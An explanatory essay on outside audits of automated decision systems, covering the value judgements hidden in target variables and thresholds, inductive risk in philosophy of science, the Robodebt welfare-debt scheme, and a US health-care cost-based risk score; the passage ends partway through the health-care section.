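# Outside audits of AI decisions and the value judgements they uncover

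## What an audit is and where value judgements enter a model

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such systems to score, rank or choose between people. An algorithm audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of one of these systems that answers a stated question or checks the system against a stated standard. An audit is external when the auditors neither built nor run the system and do not answer to anyone who built or runs it.

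Auditing AI systems from outside is a young practice. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and found 62 that audited a system in public use. Of these, 29 looked for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 looked for discrimination.

Auditors mostly look for faults, but some of what they find is better described as value judgements. A value judgement is a choice that data alone cannot settle because it depends on what or who should count, and how much. These choices are hard to spot because they appear in the software as ordinary settings, such as a column name or an unchanged default.

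### One score, from purpose to decision

Suppose a city wants fewer evictions. It employs housing advisers who can visit tenants in trouble, talk to their landlords and arrange repayment plans. The advisers cannot visit everyone, so the city commissions a model that gives each household a score, the estimated probability that the household will lose its home within a year.

The purpose already leaves open how much each person's eviction should count. A single man who would end up on a friend's sofa matters to a city that wants to spare people the harm of eviction, but he matters much less to one that mainly wants to spend less on emergency shelter, since he costs it nothing.

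Next the developers need a target variable, the quantity they train the model to predict. The city doesn't record who loses their home, so the developers use eviction orders from court records as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Tenants who move out after a threatening letter never reach a court, and the files list them as people who moved, so the model will treat tenants like them as safe.

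The training data, the past cases the model learns patterns from, come from the city's own rent accounts because those are readily available, so private tenants are missing. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that choosing what data to collect and how to collect it involves value judgements.

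Developers also make a value judgement when they choose the inputs, the facts about a household that go into its score. Including a record of past contact with social services might improve the predictions, but a family that once asked for help would then have that request counted in every later score. Leaving the record out could cause the model to miss families who would otherwise have had a visit. Accuracy will not always settle the choice, because developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but rank the same household differently.

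Training also needs an objective, the quantity that it minimizes. The simplest is the "0-1 loss", which counts each wrong prediction as one, whichever way it is wrong. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that this treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The loss also gives a missed family of five the same weight as a missed lodger, which the city may or may not want.

The threshold is the score above which the city treats a case differently. Here, households above it get a visit.

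An adviser has to see the score in some form, such as a number or a colour. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a model that predicts whether a child's return to the family will succeed. Its developers used three thresholds to divide the scores into four risk tiers, partly to keep individual workers from applying their own cut-offs. This moves discretion from the people who meet the families to the people who set the tiers, and whether that is an improvement depends on whom one trusts more.

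Finally, somebody acts on the score. The adviser may be free to skip a flagged household, or may have to justify skipping it in writing. The tenant may never learn that the score exists. Scores can also be reused for other purposes. If the city shared this one with letting agents who used it to turn applicants away, a high score would lead to rejection instead of help, even though the model had not changed.

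### Can the evidence settle it?

A developer might accept all this about purposes and targets but still hold that the prediction itself is factual, and that politics enters only before and after it. Philosophers of science had much the same argument about scientists in the 1950s.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, and they have personal biases, but a defender of neutral science can place the choice of problem outside scientific method and treat bias as a fault to correct. Rudner's own argument concerns the inside of the method. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, lays it out in four steps:

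1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. To accept a hypothesis is to decide that its probability is high enough.
3. Whether a probability is high enough depends on a value judgement.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Value judgements enter at step 3. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong, and how much risk is tolerable depends on the consequences of the error. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Accepting the first requires far more evidence. He saw the same choice about tolerable risk in statistics. When there is no effect, a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level has a one-in-twenty chance of declaring one. Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that the customary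 levels have no rigid theoretical justification. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from this reasoning. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, he argued, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child with it, and a vet whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The same probability of safety could be high enough for the monkey but not for the child. Because a single verdict on the batch cannot suit both decisions, the scientist should give the physician and the vet the probability and let each decide by what is at stake.

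Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that to report a probability of 0.9 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so reporting a probability also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. This sounds evasive, but he acknowledged that the difficulty might refute his own theory and denied only that it supported Rudner's.

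A risk score seems to put Jeffrey's proposal into practice. The developer supplies a probability, and the advisers and the letting agents each choose a threshold to suit their own purposes. His advice seems right about the threshold. If a city chooses its threshold openly, voters can hold it to account, which they can hardly do when a contractor has left the threshold in the code.

Value judgements can enter a model before it produces a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists run inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, long before they accept or reject a theory. People who later use the findings never see these choices, so they cannot weigh them. She adds that because people act on what scientists affirm, scientists cannot easily disclaim responsibility for the foreseeable harm of a mistake.

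Her best evidence is a set of microscope slides from a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and American regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists have classified the same female rat livers at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 agreed so little that they settled the classification by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline lesion benign will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will push regulators towards limits stricter than the facts warrant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, since the higher doses left other liver damage visible under the microscope.

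In the invented city, the tenants who left after a threatening letter are ambiguous cases, like the borderline slides. Whoever recorded them as "moved" chose which error to risk. A score of 0.3 is then the probability of a court order for a tenant with a city rent account, and changing the threshold cannot restore the households missing from the data.

Some philosophers still dispute Rudner's conclusion that scientists make value judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Isaac Levi held that scientists adopt their profession's standards of inference when they join it, which may leave the individual with no ethical judgement to make. Gregor Betz argues that scientists can largely avoid such judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully, though the encyclopedia notes that this does not address the earlier stages of research. These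 objections are more convincing for a physicist than for someone whose results directly inform decisions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) likewise holds that coherent social planning under uncertainty needs both knowledge and values. Someone who builds a scoring system for a city is surely closer to the adviser than to the physicist.

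In Douglas's later work, which the encyclopedia also covers, people may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. The city may therefore lower its threshold because missing a family is serious, but it may not raise a family's score because it would like to help them.

Levi's point describes software practice rather well. The machine-learning library scikit-learn classifies a case as positive at a probability of 0.5 unless the user changes the setting, and its own guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that this default is most likely not optimal. A developer who keeps the default would not recognise that she has made a value judgement, but the setting contains one, which a little algebra can identify.

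### The threshold as a ratio of costs

Let p be the probability that a household will lose its home. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means visiting a household that would have kept its home anyway. Let c_FN be the cost of a false negative, which means not visiting a household that then loses its home. Suppose correct decisions have zero cost.

If the city flags the household, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. The city should therefore flag when

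(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose the city thinks missing a family is three times as bad as wasting a visit, the ratio *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* uses as an illustration. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so an adviser should visit even some households that will probably be all right.

Suppose the letting agents get the score. For an agent, a false positive is a good tenant turned away and a false negative is a tenant who ends up in court. Someone who thinks the wrongful refusal is twice as bad would give the two errors weights of 1 and 0.5, which raises the threshold to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same ratio for its main results on allocating kidneys from deceased donors. In that study, a false positive wrongly keeps a kidney in the normal sequence of offers and a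 false negative wrongly takes it out. The study also fixed other ratios in advance, with false negatives weighted from a tenth as heavily as false positives to nine times as heavily. Across that range, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10.

The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, so using scikit-learn's default of 0.5 means treating a wasted visit as being as bad as a lost home.

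An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, starting from the threshold to find the relative weight it implies for the two kinds of error. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, though the agency may never have considered that ratio.

The rule holds only under three conditions. The scores must be real probabilities, meaning that about thirty of every hundred households scored at 0.3 lose their homes. The costs must be the same for every household, which is doubtful when some have small children. And the city must be able to visit every household it flags. If it has advisers for only forty visits, the staffing budget sets the threshold, and the value judgement is in the budget.

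### Counting the errors

Suppose the model scores 1,000 households, of which 100 will lose their homes if nobody visits. The base rate, the share of a group with the predicted outcome, is 10 per cent. A confusion matrix sorts the households into four cells by whether the system flagged them and whether they would have lost their homes without a visit. The upper half of the table gives the four cells at each of the two thresholds, with invented figures, and the lower half gives the measures that people usually compute from them.

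| | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, would lose home) | 72 | 30 |
| False positives (flagged, would keep home) | 108 | 10 |
| False negatives (not flagged, would lose home) | 28 | 70 |
| True negatives (not flagged, would keep home) | 792 | 890 |
| False positive rate | 108 of 900 = 12% | 10 of 900 = 1.1% |
| False discovery rate | 108 of 180 = 60% | 10 of 40 = 25% |
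| False positive share | 108 of 1,000 = 10.8% | 10 of 1,000 = 1% |
| False negative rate | 28 of 100 = 28% | 70 of 100 = 70% |

The false positive rate is the number of wrongly flagged households divided by the number that should not be flagged. The false discovery rate divides the same number by all flagged households, and the false positive share divides it by all households in the group. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the system misses.

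At the lower threshold, the same 108 households give a figure of 12 per cent, 60 per cent or 10.8 per cent, depending on which of these measures is used. A city that wanted to look careful would publish the 12 and a critic would publish the 60, though both figures are accurate. Where base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot in general equalise all these measures across the groups at once. Amsterdam ran into this conflict when it built a welfare check.

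Which threshold is better depends on how bad it is to miss a family compared with making a wasted visit. If a missed family is three times as bad, the weighted errors total 108 + 3 × 28 = 192 at 0.25 and 10 + 3 × 70 = 220 at 0.67, so the lower threshold is better. If a missed family is half as bad, the totals are 122 and 45, and the higher threshold is much better. Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 86.4 per cent at the lower threshold and 92 per cent at the higher. Flagging nobody would score 90 per cent, so a city that judged by accuracy would rank it above the lower threshold, which reaches 72 of the 100 families.

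Another common measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the model ranks people, so it doesn't show where anyone set the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators should instead estimate the effects of the concrete decisions people use a classifier for, and finds that common practice doesn't match conditions in health care and criminal justice.

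Even the conclusion that a model predicts well enough carries inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about a research contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the entries did poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could deprive society of some useful policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could misdirect public money and harm the people the policies were meant to help.

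### Audits, impact assessments and in-house tests

People use the word "audit" loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, separates two meanings in its guide *Examining the Black Box*. A bias audit is a test of one hypothesis about a system, usually done by outsiders after the system is in use. A regulatory inspection checks a whole system against rules, and it needs legal powers or the organisation's cooperation.

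An impact assessment is a study of how a system affects, or may affect, society. The people who build or commission the system often carry it out before launch, a practice modelled on the environmental assessments done before roads are built, though researchers and policymakers may also evaluate effects afterwards. In the invented city, an impact assessment would examine what happens to tenants if advisers start turning up uninvited. An audit would use evidence from the system itself to check whether it flags private and city tenants at the same rate.

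Developers can use every technique that outside auditors use, and with far better access, but they lack distance from their own work. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the public does not regard internal audits as independent, and organisations rarely share the results with outsiders. Internal audits also have a more basic limit, at least where value judgements are concerned. A team that chose eviction orders as its target variable will test how well the model predicts eviction orders, and it can honestly pass that test without anyone asking about the tenants who left before an order was made.

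External auditors can also miss problems. A bias audit that finds no difference between men and women shows nothing about disability, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns of this limit in single-metric tests generally. Yurrita and colleagues add that audits tend to overlook values that are hard to measure, such as whether a person can contest a decision.

Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, list four things an audit needs, which are an object to examine, some way to observe how its outputs relate to its inputs, a standard to judge it by, and somebody with the authority to respond. The standard is the hardest of these to supply for value judgements, because people disagree about what it should be. An auditor can measure a false negative rate of 28 per cent, but not whether a lost home is three times as bad as a wasted visit. She can still work out what ratio the city's threshold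 implies, show who would gain and lose under a different threshold, and ask who approved the current one. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity for scientists lay at least in being precise about which value judgements they were making.

### What an auditor can reach

What an auditor can learn depends largely on her access. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's internal parameters, and sometimes its code and training data. Much useful auditing falls between the two, when an organisation shares records but not the model.

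Testing with paired inputs requires the least access. The auditor submits two household files that differ in a single entry, such as the postcode, and compares the scores. The method comes from civil-rights research on housing and employment. Researchers would, for instance, send employers identical job applications under names that suggested different ethnic groups and count the replies. Rahman and colleagues trace today's black-box audits to those studies. If the auditor can see which households the city flags, she can also find the cut-off by gradually raising the arrears in a test file until the flag appears. She cannot learn from these tests what the model was built to predict.

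When a system responds to behaviour over time, as a social network does, auditors may write programs called sock puppets that pose as users, and record what the system shows them. They may instead recruit real users and collect what those users see, which the literature calls crowdsourcing.

A black-box audit can also use cases whose right answer the auditor already knows. In the *Gender Shades* study, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems made the most errors on women with darker skin. A repeat test a year later found that all three systems had new versions, which made fewer errors on that group. The reported reduction of 17.7 to 30.4% could mean either per cent or percentage points. Publicity about the named products probably helped bring about the improvement.

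To analyse outcome data, an auditor needs records of the scores, the decisions and what happened to people afterwards. The auditor can use these to fill in a confusion matrix for each group. But in the invented city, if an adviser's visit works, the family keeps its home, and that success looks the same in the records as a false positive. The auditor therefore also needs either data from before the visits began or some households that the city flagged but did not visit.

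An auditor who has the training data can go further and retrain the model, changing one choice to see which households cross the threshold and how many. She might replace eviction orders with any unplanned move, or drop the social-services record. Retraining is not among the five methods that Bandy adopts from earlier work, but it may reveal the most about value judgements because it identifies and counts the people affected by the developers' decision not to use the alternative.

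Auditors who inspect code and documents can see the target variable and the threshold directly. Bandy found code audits under-explored. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions that reading code is a slow and limited way to understand a large system, and recommends that inspectors also look at the staff and procedures around it. Contracts, specifications and minutes, if they exist, may show who chose a setting and why, but Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. Researchers have begun to test by experiment how much of this access auditors need to reach sound conclusions.

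## Robodebt and the argument for outside questioning

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explained how it worked. People on benefits had told Centrelink, the welfare agency, what they earned each fortnight. The government took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the figures disagreed, the person had to explain the difference. If they did not, the government declared a debt and could take the money from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

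Robodebt depended on spreading a person's income evenly across fortnights, which officials called income averaging. The law tied a person's benefit to what she actually earned in each fortnight, and an average cannot show that.

### How averaging produced a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The tax office knows only that she earned A$26,000 over the year. Spread evenly over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit.

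The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, she would be due only 600 − 0.5 × 900, or A$150. The calculation shows an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she actually owes nothing.

Averaging also goes wrong for people who stay on benefits all year. Under the same invented rules, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next. He is due A$600 in the fortnights without work and nothing in the others. His average is also A$1,000, which would entitle him to A$150 every fortnight. That is A$300 for each pair of fortnights, instead of the A$600 he received. Over the year, he builds up an apparent debt of A$3,900, although Centrelink paid him the right amount every time.

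Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney (2026) points out that the government already held data that contradicted any assumption of steady incomes.

### Who had to prove what

A gap between two income figures is a fair reason to ask somebody a question. The value judgement is about who has to look for the old payslips when there is no good answer, and who bears the loss if they can't be found. Robodebt made the recipient responsible for both. Rudner had asked how much evidence is enough, given how serious a mistake would be. Under Robodebt, one averaged figure and a missing reply were enough, and the recipient paid for the mistakes.

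A government could defend that choice, because a recipient knows where she worked and asking her is cheaper than writing to her former employers. Parliament could have debated such a rule and perhaps made exceptions for people who were ill or whose employer had closed, but it never did. Carney lists the reversed burden of proof among the scheme's legal faults, along with averaging and the failure to apply the correct standard of proof.

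Recipients often could not meet the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. Recipients had to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements online. Some could not respond at all because of disability or distress.

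According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Carney, drawing on the later public inquiry, gives a higher count of 526,000 people affected, with 794,000 debts. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

### The people who objected

The first objections came from the government's own lawyers, before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might not comply. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law.

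The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later traced what happened to that warning in an account that Beach quotes at length. Officials drew up a proposal for cabinet in early March that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, knew of the earlier advice and failed to ask why it had apparently reversed. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

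So the internal lawyers did find the fault, but they had no power to stop the scheme, and the cabinet that approved it never saw their advice.

Recipients complained from the start, and by the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy. The commission concluded that it had become apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It also found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

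Some recipients went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider a decision from scratch and replace it. Carney counts around 210 rulings against the scheme at the tribunal's first tier, none of which the government appealed. First-tier hearings were private, the tribunal did not publish its reasons at that level, and each ruling settled only one person's case. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and possibly a ruling that undid every other debt. The commission found that the government avoided appeals for that reason.

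Few people got as far as the tribunal. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 cases, reached any external review. Applicants first had to go through two internal reviews, although the law required only one. The department also routinely did not issue the final decision people needed before they could appeal.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had strong powers but did not use all of them. Carney reports that the commission found a culture of "keeping in with government" in the Ombudsman's office, which left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. According to Beach, the commission also found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had helped to obtain one of those reports.

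The scheme ended only when a case reached a court. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court held that Robodebt was unlawful because averaged income gave no real evidence of a debt. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income that month. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government reduced the debts based on averaging to zero and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

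A class action had also begun in November 2019, and the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme then used its powers to obtain more than 958,000 documents from the government, and it heard 115 witnesses. Many of the documents were new to the lawyers in the class action, who used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

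That claim never went to trial. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. Better access to documents was therefore worth several hundred million dollars to the people affected.

Even the settlement leaves part of the burden on the people who received Robodebt letters. Those who answered with their own income records, so that Centrelink never raised an averaged debt against them, get no compensation for that work. Beach thought this fair because they had never received an unlawful debt. Everyone else had to register, which the first settlement had not required. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

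### A rule without machine learning

Robodebt applied a simple rule that anyone can check by hand, and it used no machine learning. Carney considers it a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making. The government had already been matching tax records with benefit records, but under Robodebt it let the process run without human investigators.

A law confined to artificial intelligence might have missed Robodebt. The Australian Senate committee's definition, which Carney quotes, covers systems that produce predictions or decisions "without explicit programming", but a programmer could write Robodebt's averaging rule in one line.

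Robodebt also shows that even simple systems can need outside questioning. People could not challenge its simple rule because the government kept its workings secret. Scrutiny does not always need special tools, either. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson's *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* found that many of the most notable investigations relied on reporting and on basic observation of a system's purpose, policies, inputs and outputs. Robodebt is weaker evidence about how to audit a model that has learned its own rules from data, because most of the effort there may go into finding the fault.

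### Why outsiders should be able to ask

The oldest argument is that a person should be able to learn the reasons for a decision against her and appeal it. This is partly a matter of respect, but it also helps to get the facts right. The woman in the example knows that she lost her job halfway through the year, which is information the software lacks. If the letter had shown her the A$26,000 and the division by 26, she could have spotted the mistake in a minute. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the real letters gave no basis for the debts, so recipients could not assess whether the debts were wrong.

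In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) proposes that someone is accountable to a group if its members can ask him for information about what he did, discuss it with him, and impose a sanction. Robodebt's recipients could barely do the first. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that wherever government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should have access to the rules and algorithms.

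Australia has since done some of this. Carney reports that a new tribunal can publish its key rulings and must tell ministers about problems that affect many people. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law will have to disclose that they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people, but they won't have to disclose how the programs work.

Appeals alone would still miss a good deal, because they depend on individuals with the time and nerve to bring them, and they examine cases one by one. Someone therefore has to examine the rule itself. In a later example that Carney gives, an automated system that cut off unemployment payments was inconsistent with the legislation from April 2022, and the tribunal did not detect this.

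The scale of automation makes outside questioning more urgent. Staff raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand before Robodebt, which raised 20,000 a week. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people on her own list, and a colleague who applies the rule differently may notice. Software repeats the same mistake in every file, so there are no differing decisions for colleagues to compare. Uniformity also means that one correction fixes every later decision, but this helps only if somebody finds the error early.

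The people who build a system are badly placed to look for such errors because they usually want it to succeed. Robodebt's officials had savings to deliver, and the commission described "a pervasive sense of pressure" that filtered down the management hierarchy. A private developer has sales to make. The same conflict of interest arises when AI companies choose who evaluates their models. Even an honest person who needs a project to work can easily accept the first reassuring answer.

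Robodebt's officials also made a choice that belonged to a legislature when they designed a data-matching process that required citizens to disprove debts. Robodebt is an extreme case because the cabinet paper hid the choice. In a predictive model, such as one that screens reports of child abuse, developers can make policy just by picking the inputs. An outside auditor has no more right to make these choices than the developers do, but she can point them out to the people who have that right, which nobody did for Robodebt.

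### Would a human reviewer have been enough?

Politicians often answer these worries by promising a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the software proposes. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that when critics compared automated assessments for disability support with Robodebt, the minister Bill Shorten replied that the assessments had a human in the loop.

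A good reviewer would have caught many of the false debts. But at 20,000 debts a week, spending half an hour on each file would have required about 270 full-time reviewers. If the department had employed far fewer, each would have had time only to glance at the recipient's figure and the conflicting tax office figure, and would probably have believed the tax office.

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that examiners who look for fraud may rely too heavily on an AI system's risk score, and that this is a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure. Incentives can also encourage reviewers to agree with the score. A reviewer who wrongly overrides it is responsible for the mistake, but she can blame the software if she wrongly agrees. Agreeing also saves time if she must justify every override in writing.

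A reviewer is a safeguard when she has information the software lacks, has time to use it, and can change the outcome without being penalised. In Robodebt, a reviewer would have needed to get the payslips before raising the debt, but the scheme was meant to avoid that work.

An outside auditor can test whether reviewers think for themselves by slipping files with deliberately wrong scores into their work and counting how many they correct, or by asking them to decide some cases before they see the score. If reviewers approve nearly every wrong score, the agency has an automated system, even if it tells the public otherwise. Ugale similarly wants pilots and audits to cover how people use these tools as well as whether the model is accurate.

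### Objections to outside scrutiny

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that human decisions are also opaque and biased, and that algorithms may be easier to examine. Much of this is persuasive. An auditor can't rerun a caseworker's decision with one fact changed, and the caseworker may not know her own reasons. The auditor can run that test on software thousands of times. The department had already used averaging, Robodebt's central fault, before the scheme existed.

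However, an algorithm is easier to examine only if its owner lets someone examine it and keeps proper records. The department had not marked which debts came from averaging. According to Carney, staff counting the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission had to search the debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. The objection is still right that an auditor should compare a system with the human process it replaced, because a flawed model may treat people better than the caseworkers did.

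Another worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. This is a serious concern for software that selects cases for fraud checks. If cheats learn that round-number rents attract attention, they will claim A$1,013 instead of a round number. But this concern did not justify hiding Robodebt's rule. The income figures came from the tax office, so recipients who knew the formula could have done little to game it, but they could have noticed that it was wrong.

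Carney argues that transparency about automated decisions in social security should be unqualified and include access to the code on request. He seems right about rules that determine what somebody owes. Publishing the code of a fraud-selection model probably goes too far, because the risk that people will game the model can justify keeping some details from the public. That risk is a poor reason to keep them from auditors, though, and the agency could show auditors the code in confidence.

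Trade secrets raise a similar problem, and Kun accepts that disclosure can conflict with intellectual property, as well as with safety and privacy. A company that has spent years on a model can fairly complain if a regulator publishes it. But auditors can inspect a model without publishing it, as accountants do with companies' books, and a public agency can insist on that access before it signs a contract. The company may then keep its code from competitors, but it has a much weaker claim to hide what the model predicts and which facts about people it uses, at least when a government acts on the result.

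The secrecy around Robodebt came from the state itself. Australian law exempts cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests, and the government has rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to repeal the exemption.

Audits also cost money, but so did Robodebt. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) reports that the scheme lost the government about A$565 million instead of saving anything. That figure predates the second settlement, which includes up to A$60 million just for administering the payments. An audit costing A$5 million would be worth buying if it had a better than one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a failure costing A$500 million.

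It is easy to pick out an expensive failure in hindsight, though, and most systems are much smaller. A council that automates bookings for its swimming pool does not need a team of auditors. Cost is a good reason not to audit every system to the same depth, but it is also a reason to audit early. Carney recounts that when problems emerged with how Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, handled irregular earnings, the government declined to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much.

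A harder objection is that outsiders questioned Robodebt for years and the scheme continued. If 210 tribunal rulings made no difference, an auditor's report might not have either.

Robodebt gives good reason to doubt audits that end with a report. The tribunal could rule only on individual cases and in private, and the ombudsman could investigate but held back. The court could rule publicly on whether the method was legal, and the scheme stopped. An auditor with the documents and the right to publish could have shown Parliament the lawyers' 2014 warning, but someone would still have needed the power to act on it.

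The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use as well as their technical workings. In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, the government committed to developing a framework for regulating automated decisions in federal agencies.

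## A health-care risk score and the choice of what to predict

Robodebt miscalculated people's debts, but a model can predict its target variable accurately and still steer help away from the people who need it most, if its developers chose an unsuitable target. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that helps American hospitals decide which patients get extra care.

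Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The study does not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from the insurance and health-services company UnitedHealth Group.

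The researchers studied all primary-care patients on risk-based contracts at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Under such a contract, a hospital typically loses money if its patients cost more than expected. The main sample had 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White, all insured. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

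Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, laboratory tests also showed worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney function in Black patients, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher.

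### How predicting cost disadvantaged Black patients

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines, procedures and detailed costs. Its developers left race out of the inputs.

Sick people generally cost more than healthy ones, but spending also depends on the care that people receive, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. On average, they cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. The second is that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse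 treatment from them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's. A model predicts these costs perfectly, and the hospital selects everyone with predicted costs of $12,000 or more. A White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient with four will cost $9,600, so she needs a fifth to qualify. Better cost predictions cannot help her, because the model already predicts costs without error.

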